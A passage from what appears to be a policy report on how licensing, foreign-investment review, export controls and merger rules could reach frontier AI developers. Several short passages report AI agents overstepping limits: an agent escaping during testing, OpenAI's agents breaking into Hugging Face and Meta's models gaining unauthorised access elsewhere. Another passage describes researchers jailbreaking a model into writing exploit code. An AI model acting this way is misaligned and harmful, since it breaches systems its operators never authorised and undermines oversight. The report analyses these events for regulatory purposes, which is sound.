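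A developer could avoid such a condition, however, by raising the same amount from an American fund, or by giving the foreign fund no vote and no board seat. The condition would then bind the companies with the fewest other sources of finance, which would not necessarily be those with the most dangerous models. It might also make foreign money more expensive for a small laboratory than for a technology company that can pay for AI research from its own profits.

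Even where CFIUS can review an investment in a developer, stronger general laws may narrow its role. CFIUS can close a case without conditions if other laws adequately address the danger. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's audit requirements, a foreign-backed developer could argue that its models already received enough outside scrutiny and that CFIUS should only restrict the investor's access to the model weights.

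## Licences and registration

CFIUS has to find that the foreign investor poses a danger, while a licensing authority can examine the business itself. A company that runs a nuclear reactor or a bank needs a licence for as long as it operates, whoever owns it. The authority can attach conditions when it grants the licence, change them when it learns something new, and suspend or withdraw the licence if the company breaks them. It also decides whether a buyer may take over the business, and it keeps its powers over the licence after the deal closes.

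Suspension can be a much larger threat than a fine. In the earlier example, it took a penalty of about $1.33 billion to deter a company from breaking a condition. A developer with $30 billion of annual revenue would lose that much in about sixteen days if a regulator took all its models offline.

But a suspension also hurts customers, so a regulator may hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and power companies rely on. A narrower restriction is easier to carry out. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it managed its risks better. Wells Fargo kept serving its customers, but the Fed did not lift the cap until June 2025. An AI regulator could stop a developer from releasing a more capable model until it had fixed its testing, while leaving its older models on sale.

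### How regulators vet a buyer

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may transfer control of a reactor's operating licence, directly or indirectly, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents in writing. This covers the purchase of a parent company, so an owner can't avoid review by selling shares instead of the plant. The buyer must show that it will have qualified staff. Unless it is a regulated utility, it must also estimate the plant's operating costs for five years and show where the money will come from. If the new licence holder is a thinly funded subsidiary, the NRC often requires a support agreement from the parent and forbids the subsidiary to cancel it without NRC consent.

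Banking has two main procedures for reviewing changes of control. An individual who wants 25 percent of a bank's voting shares, or in many cases only 10 percent, must give the bank's federal regulator 60 days' notice under the Change in Bank Control Act. The regulator can object if the buyer's finances might endanger the bank, or if the buyer or the proposed managers lack competence, experience or integrity. A company that wants control normally needs the Federal Reserve's prior approval under the stricter Bank Holding Company Act. If the Fed relies on the company's promises when it approves the deal, it treats them as written conditions, which it can enforce with orders and fines.

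Both systems would translate fairly easily to a frontier developer:

| Question | Reactor | Bank | Possible version for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the buyer competent? | Qualified technical staff | Experienced and honest owners and managers | Staff who can test for dangerous capabilities and protect model weights |
| Can it pay? | Five years of operating costs, and money to dismantle the plant | Enough capital to absorb losses | Funds for testing and security that do not depend on the next release |
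| What can the regulator require? | A guarantee from the parent company | More capital, or limits on dealings with the new owner | A guaranteed safety budget |
| Who checks afterwards? | Inspectors stationed at the plant | Examiners who visit regularly | Evaluators who work inside the developer |

A regulator applying such a test could easily show a nexus, because the statute would make the buyer's ability to run the business safely part of the decision. The review would still cover only what the sale changes. When reviewing a licence transfer, the NRC normally refuses to hear complaints about a plant's existing design or operation, because it handles those under the licence. An AI authority that reviewed transfers without a licensing regime would have no other process for handling such complaints.

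### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of New York's General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but under the text that the New York State Senate publishes, the developer mostly has to disclose its identity and ownership.

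The developer must list its business names, its main address, its New York offices and three people whom officials can contact. If it or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50 percent or more, so going public probably shortened the list Anthropic will have to file. If a technology company bought 40 percent of a listed developer, the developer would not have to name the buyer, whereas a bank regulator would review a purchase of that size in a bank in advance.

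The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the filed information changes materially. This is much weaker than a transfer review, because the section does not require notice before a sale and the office may learn of a new owner only after closing. The section also refers to ownership of the model, so a sale of the developer's shares might not count as a transfer, since the same company would still own the model. For a private developer, the share sale would still be a material change, because the filed list of owners would be out of date.

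Large developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers file, one with revenue of $500 million and four with $20 billion each. With equal shares, each would pay $2 million. If shares were based on revenue, the smallest would pay about $62,000. The choice matters little to the larger developers but could annoy a company that has only just crossed the threshold.

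The section allows for exceptions but lists none. The exclusions come from the terms set out in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need not file. A government body that trains its own model also seems to be exempt, because the Act defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation.

Section 1428 only creates a register of developers. The office can probably reject an incomplete statement, but not a complete one from a company it considers dangerous. It decides the form of the statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office", so it could treat a statement with missing answers as not filed. It might also add a question about who tests the developer's models. But the section sets no standard of fitness and gives the office no power to deny, suspend or revoke registration. If a developer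 answered that nobody outside the company had tested its latest model, the office would have to accept the answer.

The sanctions also fit a register. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, and collect any unpaid assessment. A year without a statement would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest large developer. The penalty clause uses the term "large frontier model", which the Act never defines, but a court would probably work out what the legislature meant. The ban on operating without a statement may be a stronger threat than the fine. A separate New York statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, and she could try to use it against a developer that refused to file.

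### Federal control over releases in 2026

Federal officials have no licensing statute for AI either, but in June 2026 they took a frontier model off the market. Earlier that month, on 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary scheme. It told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

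The order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models narrowly. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not meet it.

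On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber-defence partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

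Officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

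The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials regularly send these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The department's letter was new in covering every foreign person in the world.

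Its legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. The department also had to treat a foreigner's use of the model inside the United States as a "release" of technology. But users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, and the department's own earlier rules had held that potential access alone is not a release. Officials could respond that a rival can train its own model on a large number of answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

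No court had ruled on the question when the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that a customer with employees in Canada had sued to cancel the directive, but Anthropic complied at once. The bargaining formula predicts this compliance, because waiting for a court would have cost the company money every day.

Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after training an additional filter. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s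 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

Officials got a developer to change a safeguard in under three weeks, faster than any merger or foreign investment review described above. The gain in safety was probably small. Every model Anthropic tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code, and the new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic has an interest in minimising the flaw, but it says the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Some of the commitments also continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government.

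While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration agreed to a broad launch on about 8 July.

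### Whether this is licensing in practice

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had made the argument more fully in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step creates a licence, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 voluntarily, but the government had just shut down a competitor's model.

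Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as setting up an involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system the worst kind of licensing because officials acted arbitrarily and only after the release. It also suggests that they were punishing Anthropic for the earlier dispute over military uses of its models.

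A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the same story, from July, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which companies could have the latest models.

Conner's description is almost literally correct for Anthropic in June, since the letter imposed a licence requirement, and it fits GPT-5.6 fairly well. Later events are harder to judge because the rules are secret. An official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*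 (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Government purchasing could make the framework compulsory without another export order. Tillipman describes how an agency might first score bidders higher if their models have been through the review, and later refuse to consider bidders whose models have not. A contractor that builds on someone else's model would then pass the requirement on to the developer. FedRAMP, a federal security review for cloud services, followed a similar path. It began as guidance and in practice became a condition of selling to the government. A developer that lost a contract this way could challenge the visible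 terms of the tender, but perhaps not the classified test behind them.

The federal arrangement gives the government the power of a licensing system but gives developers few of the protections that licence holders usually have. A reactor operator knows the rules, has a licence with a fixed term and can demand a hearing if the NRC tries to revoke it. A developer facing the federal framework has no published standard to meet, and the order gives it no rights enforceable in court. Members of Congress also questioned whether the Commerce Department had skipped legally required consultation and public notice before sending its letter to Anthropic (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

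### China's registration of AI services

China's system works much more like a licence than New York's register does, although officials call it filing. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot. By the end of 2024 the regulator had completed filings for 302 services. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed can use a simpler local registration.

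The developer first tests its own service. Under technical guidance from 2024, the test bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers should be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should not answer, without refusing too many ordinary ones. Officials can then run their own tests and ask for changes before they accept the filing. A company that launches without a filing risks an order to suspend the service.

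Much of the testing concerns political content, but it also covers discrimination, privacy and other harms. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the Chinese government holds a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output. The system shows that a government can test hundreds of services before launch without stopping its AI industry. It provides much less evidence about catastrophic risk, because the rules exempt models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public. An agent that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did, would have escaped before the company made its filing.

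China's filing rules also do little when a company changes owners. A provider has ten working days to report a change to its filed information, so officials learn about a new owner after the change. The order that undid Meta's purchase of Manus came from a different authority under separate rules.

### The debate over a frontier licence

Proposals for a formal licence predate the events of 2026. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability that could also revoke licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system the same year. Some recent proposals are narrower. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access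 to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

The main advantage of a licence over deal conditions is that it would cover developers that never merge, list or take foreign money. Officials could also ask about safety directly, instead of presenting it as a matter of competition or national security. Regulators would need a reliable way to tell which models are dangerous. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the executive order is a start, because a mandatory system could also use the order's classified benchmark.

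Critics worry that a licence would protect the largest companies from competition. A review costing $10 million per model would take 2 percent of annual revenue from a developer with sales of $500 million, but 0.05 percent from one with $20 billion. The secrecy of the federal framework adds to the problem. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage, and public funding for evaluations would reduce the cost for smaller companies.

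Exempting competitors altogether would create a different problem. The federal review excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). This spares many small developers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. If such a model is as capable as one that needs a licence, the case for reviewing it before release is stronger than the case for reviewing the licensed one.

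Delay is a serious problem in an industry that releases several important models a year. OpenAI complained that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept its best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. A licensing authority could shorten the wait by testing a model while the developer finishes its own checks, and by working to a fixed deadline. If the deadline passed without a decision, however, the law would have to either allow the release of an unexamined model or block a possibly harmless one. A sensible compromise would be to approve minor updates automatically but require a decision on models much more capable than any already on the market.

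The danger of political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. Kristian Stout of the market-oriented International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even a voluntary review could give future administrations too much leverage over developers. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access before an election, or holding back a model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. Officials could also demand changes to a chatbot's political answers, as Chinese regulators do.

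Supporters of licensing reply that this is a reason to write the power into law, because officials have already used it without a statute. A statute could limit refusals to listed dangers, require written reasons and give developers a quick appeal. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the testing methods and accredit outside assessors, and have the NSA keep only sensitive threat details secret. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licence for model weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

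These safeguards would help, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress can no longer rely on making the licensing agency independent. Developers would therefore depend mainly on the courts. A court can overturn an unjustified refusal, but the model may be out of date by then.

A legislature that found a full licence too risky could adopt banking's review of transfers of control. New York could amend section 1428 to require 60 days' notice before anyone takes control of a large frontier developer, and let its office object if the buyer could not show that it had the staff and money to keep the developer's safety commitments. This would give officials far less power over releases than a licence would, and most developers would rarely encounter it. But it would do nothing about a developer that was careless from the start and whose control never changed.

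## Which frontier AI deals face a review

Frontier AI developers are rarely acquired. They raise money by selling minority stakes, rent computers under long contracts and hire whole teams away from smaller companies. Most of these deals close without any known review by a public authority.

### Ten large deals

The table covers ten deals of at least $10 billion from January 2025 to early December 2026. In each, a frontier developer raised money, restructured, listed, changed owners or bought into another company. The sample was chosen to include every common type of deal, but it leaves out some deals of this size, such as SpaceX's stock market listing. A deal counts as reviewed only if the review is public. Merger filings and CFIUS notices are normally confidential, so some of the deals marked "none known" may have been reviewed.

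| Deal | Date | Size | Gate | Reviewer | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta buys 49 percent of Scale AI and hires its chief executive | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | None known | – | None known |
| OpenAI restructures | October 2025 | $130 billion (the nonprofit's stake) | Charity law | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Yes |
| xAI raises a private round | January 2026 | $20 billion | None known | – | None known |
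| SpaceX buys xAI | February 2026 | $250 billion | None known | – | None known |
| Anthropic raises a round co-led by Singapore's sovereign fund | February 2026 | $30 billion | None known | – | None known |
| OpenAI raises a round, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | March 2026 | $122 billion | None known | – | None known |
| Google invests in Anthropic | April 2026 | $10 billion, with up to $30 billion more | None known | – | None known |
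| Anthropic raises another round | May 2026 | $65 billion | None known | – | None known |
| OpenAI raises more private money | November 2026 | $11 billion | None known | – | None known |
| Anthropic lists its shares | November 2026 | $81 billion | Stock market listing | SEC | No |

Two of the ten deals went through a known review, and only the review of OpenAI's restructuring led to safety conditions. The private rounds and the listing raised $329 billion in total, excluding Google's investment because Anthropic's May round may include part of it. Of these, only the listing, which raised $81 billion, or about a quarter of the total, faced a known review, and the SEC could not have asked for safer models. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus was too small for the table. Including it would add a third review, by China, but no safety condition.

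SpaceX's purchase of xAI is the largest acquisition in the table. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) puts xAI's share of the combined value at $250 billion. The deal closed on 2 February, the day Musk announced it, according to Nevada records cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. The companies may have filed in secret and waited the usual thirty days beforehand, but they probably didn't need to, because American rules exempt mergers between companies that the same person already controls.

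A much smaller OpenAI deal did need a formal filing. In April 2026 the European Commission received notice of a joint venture between OpenAI and SoftBank in Japan, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission received notification of OpenAI OpCo, SoftBank Group Corp* (2026). EU merger rules can cover a joint venture on another continent if its parents have enough revenue and share control of it, but they do not cover a $122 billion investment that gives nobody control.

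Regulators still examine ordinary purchases of whole companies. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI models and hurt its rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the agreement, but the reported questions are all about competition. The department also said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI, so it seems unlikely to interpret merger law broadly in order to slow a developer down.

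### Minority stakes

A company can own a large and valuable stake in a developer without controlling it. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in 2025 and could not own more than 15 percent, according to Data Center Dynamics. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to a board observer. Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic from 2023, and Fortune (2026) reports that this stake had grown to roughly $74 billion on paper, all of it in convertible notes and nonvoting shares.

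Such investors can still have influence. The CMA's *Full text decision* on Google and Anthropic lists a contract to supply computing power and a right to advise Anthropic on significant business issues. The companies had put some of these terms in a private side letter, first signed in October 2022. The CMA found out about the rights only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon's stake. The CMA concluded that Google did not have enough influence for the partnership to count as a merger.

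British law sets a lower threshold for review than EU law. The CMA can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy, while the European Commission needs a lasting change of control. WilmerHale's *AI and EU Merger Control* explains that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but first acquired it when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. To review the later partnership, the CMA had to find that Microsoft had moved from influence to control. It found that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had by then found other investors and other suppliers of computing power. After the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI.

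This result is typical. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals between AI laboratories and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of these deals fell outside merger law.

Legislators could close this route by requiring notice of any stake above, say, 10 percent in a frontier developer, voting or non-voting, and of any side agreements. Vaithyanathan warns that a test broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investment. A rule that applied only to the handful of companies above the SB 53 thresholds would avoid much of that problem. No major jurisdiction had adopted such a rule by late 2026. The European Commission recognised in its draft merger guidelines, published in April, that a stake without control can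 harm competition, but the guidelines only affect how it assesses deals it already has the power to review.

Notifying an authority of a deal would not by itself lead to a safety condition. The authority would still need a link between the deal and the condition, and a purchase of non-voting shares rarely provides one.

### Licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff

In March 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million for access to the models of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and hired most of its staff, including the chief executive. Inflection remained a separate company. Authorities disagreed about whether this was a merger and whether they could review it.

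- The European Commission decided that Microsoft had in effect gained control of a business, but Inflection's revenue was too low for EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case anyway. Then the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the cancer-testing company Grail, that a national authority cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. The member states withdrew their requests and the case ended.
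- Germany also reviews deals on the basis of their price, which can catch a valuable start-up with little revenue. But the start-up must have a substantial presence in the country, and Pi had too few German users.
- Britain's CMA treated the deal as a merger and cleared it, because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter.
- Brazil used a call-in power to order a review, on the view that the deal had the same economic substance as an ordinary acquisition.

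In the United States, the FTC opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid review. Similar deals followed anyway. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, list Amazon's deal with Adept, Google's deals with Character.AI and Windsurf, Meta's with Scale AI, and Nvidia's with the chip designer Groq. Google paid $2.4 billion in the Windsurf deal, and the Groq deal was worth $20 billion.

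The American filing rules apply to purchases of voting shares, assets or interests in unincorporated businesses. A job offer is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence is usually not read as one either, because the start-up can still license its technology to others. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) says it is unsettled whether the two together amount to buying assets. Under a federal regulation, the agencies must ignore any device that companies use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. To use this regulation, they would need evidence of why the companies chose that structure.

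The Justice Department is investigating how Nvidia structured its deal with Groq. It has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek fines, but is unlikely to force the companies to undo the deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The fine for closing a deal without a required filing is about $53,000 a day. A full year of fines would cost Nvidia around $19 million, or 0.1 percent of what it agreed to pay, so a buyer in a hurry might accept the risk.

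A change to the filing rules could solve most of this. A rule that counted licence fees and payments to departing staff towards the price of a deal, and required notice of any deal above $500 million, would have required filings for the Inflection, Windsurf and Groq deals. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman said the agency had begun to examine whether such deals need a filing, but by the middle of the year neither federal agency had brought a case over one. Washington, Colorado and California now require merging companies to send them copies of some federal filings, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). These state rules do not help when a deal has no federal filing.

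Some European countries have gone further. Denmark, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden can call in deals for review even when they fall below the normal thresholds. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai and referred it to the European Commission, which cleared it without conditions. Nvidia then challenged the referral in court, and the court had not ruled as of July 2026. If Nvidia wins, national call-in powers will no longer be a reliable way to bring small AI deals before the Commission.

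Hiring deals can also separate a team from its employer's safety commitments, and a filing rule would not solve that. Suppose Inflection had promised a regulator that outsiders would test every new model. The promise would have stayed with Inflection while most of the people who built its models went to Microsoft, which had made no such promise. A condition would have to bind whoever next employs the team and uses the technology, but a regulator can hardly impose that on a company that is not party to the agreement.

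### Compute contracts

A developer can also get what it needs from a large technology company by buying computing power instead of selling shares, though it usually does both. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion of the company's 2026 funding round, along with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing power from Nvidia. Google's investment in Anthropic came with a promise to support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. FTC staff (2025) studied earlier partnerships of this kind and found that some developers had to spend much of the cloud company's investment on that company's own services.

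A supplier that can cut off a developer's access to computers may have more power over the developer than a shareholder with a 14 percent non-voting stake. The supplier may also learn from billing and technical support when the developer is preparing a large training run. Yet an ordinary supply contract doesn't transfer shares or a business, so none of the five gates normally covers it.

Some reformers want to bring cloud providers under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which places duties on very large platforms, or to ban them from developing models that compete with their customers'. The Commission planned to decide later in 2026 whether to designate cloud services under the Act. The Act's duties would be about fair access for competitors. A more useful rule for safety would require cloud providers to check that a customer had completed certain tests before it started a training run above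 10²⁶ operations, so that the check came before the model existed. But this would be a standing obligation on cloud providers, and would apply whether or not there was a deal to review.

### Foreign money, relocation and private funding

Sovereign funds have become important investors in American developers. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, led Anthropic's February round with the American firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). The Abu Dhabi investor MGX also helped lead the round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Qatar's fund has invested in xAI. If these stakes were passive, CFIUS probably had no power to review them. SoftBank's position is less clear. It has invested about $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of around 13 percent, according to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026). A stake that large may well have required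 a confidential filing somewhere.

Congress could close this route by requiring foreign governments' funds to notify CFIUS of any large stake in a frontier developer, even a passive one. Such a requirement seems unlikely soon, because the Trump administration has promised to keep welcoming passive investment.

Moving abroad does not reliably let a developer avoid review. Manus moved to Singapore, and China still undid its sale. Merger rules mostly depend on where a company has sales or assets, and CFIUS can review a foreign company's American operations wherever its head office is. To avoid review, an American developer would have to move its researchers and computers as well as its registration, which would be slow and expensive. Lawmakers could also require consent before a developer moves its model weights abroad. So far, only OpenAI is known to have promised even to give notice before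 moving its headquarters.

Staying private is much easier than listing. A private company still can't lie to its investors, but it doesn't have to publish a prospectus. OpenAI has postponed its listing and reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Congress could require a prospectus from any frontier developer above a certain valuation, listed or not. New York's disclosure statement is a small step in that direction, though it mainly covers ownership.

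Private investors attach conditions to their money. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI, $35 billion depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). By early October Amazon had reportedly paid in full. OpenAI had not listed, so it had presumably reached the milestone or renegotiated the terms. Google's further $30 billion for Anthropic depends on performance targets, as Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports. Large investments can therefore be paid in stages, with later payments depending on whether the developer passes a test. But the known tests reward a developer for getting bigger or more capable, and an investor has little reason to add a test that would delay its own returns.

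### Developers that don't need outside money

Google and Meta can pay for their models from advertising revenue. When Google decides to spend another $10 billion on training, it moves money within one corporate group, and no authority reviews the decision. The same is now largely true of xAI. It raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026 (Singh, 2026, *Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal*), and a month later it belonged to SpaceX, which can fund it directly.

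Deal review therefore falls mainly on developers that need outside funding. Nothing suggests that they are more careless than other developers. Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, yet Meta could pay for its next model without asking an investor or a regulator. If each funding round required a month of outside testing, Anthropic would have faced that requirement at least twice in the first half of 2026, while Meta might not have faced it at all. The requirement would also give developers a reason to sell themselves to a rich parent company, since they would then no longer need funding rounds.

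This problem may get worse. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, and both have needed enormous amounts of outside capital, so a rule that covered private funding rounds would have reached them both. But Anthropic (2026) said in May that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. If the leading developers become profitable enough to pay for their own training, they will need fewer approvals just as their models become more powerful. Reforming deal review can't fix this, because regulators would have no funding round to review.

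### Whether reviews happen when models are dangerous

Developers raise money about as often as they release important models. Anthropic's February and May rounds were fifteen weeks apart, Google invested in between, and Anthropic listed in November. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 twelve days after the May round. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, according to ChatAI's *Google and Amazon Pour Combined $65B Into Anthropic in the Same Week*, and GPT-5.6 in June. If every large round needed approval, an authority could examine each developer several times a year.

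Known approvals are far less frequent. OpenAI has had one, in October 2025, and has released several models since. If a developer faces a thirty-day review once every eighteen months, a review is under way on about one day in eighteen, so an accident on a random date will almost certainly happen when there is no review. Conditions can stay in force between reviews, but they then have an effect only if someone monitors compliance.

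Even in a well-timed review of a funding round, evaluators can test only existing models, while the money pays for chips and data centres that will train the next generation. An evaluator who examined Anthropic's released models in February 2026 would have learned fairly little about what a model trained with the new money could do. A condition on financing would have to apply to future models, and the authority would have to write it before anyone knew what those models could do.

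The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came nine months after the attorneys general had approved OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had by then sent the SEC a draft of its listing documents, so the SEC may have been able to review the listing, but only for disclosure. A better opportunity for review came in the autumn. By early October, less than three months after the break-in, Nvidia and SoftBank had each reportedly made their last $10 billion payment to OpenAI, but no authority is known to have had a say in whether those payments went ahead.

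The FTC has general investigative powers, so it did not have to wait for a deal to investigate AI developers. Earlier in 2026 it opened an investigation that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October it subpoenaed the two developers for records of safety incidents. Neither company could have avoided the subpoenas by changing how it raised money.

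## How well deal conditions have worked in other industries

Authorities review frontier developers' deals so rarely that a condition has to keep working long after the deal closes. Other industries have decades of experience with such conditions. Judging their record means asking whether companies did what they promised and, separately, whether the promises achieved what the authority wanted. A company may also promise something it had already planned to do, in which case complying changes nothing.

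### Studies of merger remedies

Competition agencies have the longest record. The FTC (2017) studied the 89 merger orders it issued from 2006 to 2012. The economist John Kwoka combined about 50 academic studies of prices after mergers, which he summarises in *Merger Remedies* (2016) alongside a similar European study from the University of East Anglia. He later dropped cases that did not belong in the sample, which lowered his estimates. *Reviving Merger Control* (2018) gives the corrected figures. Italy's competition authority reviewed its own practice in the OECD's *Ex-Post Assessment of Merger Remedies* (2023).

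| Study | Sample and method | Main result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 89 orders; interviews with buyers, rivals and customers for 50 of them, questionnaires or agency files for the rest | Competition survived or recovered in more than 80 percent of the 50 | The agency judged its own work, mostly without measuring prices |
| Kwoka | About 50 studies comparing prices after a merger with prices of similar products | Prices rose 5.6 percent after divestitures and over 13 percent after behavioural conditions | Very few cases with remedies, and no margins of error |
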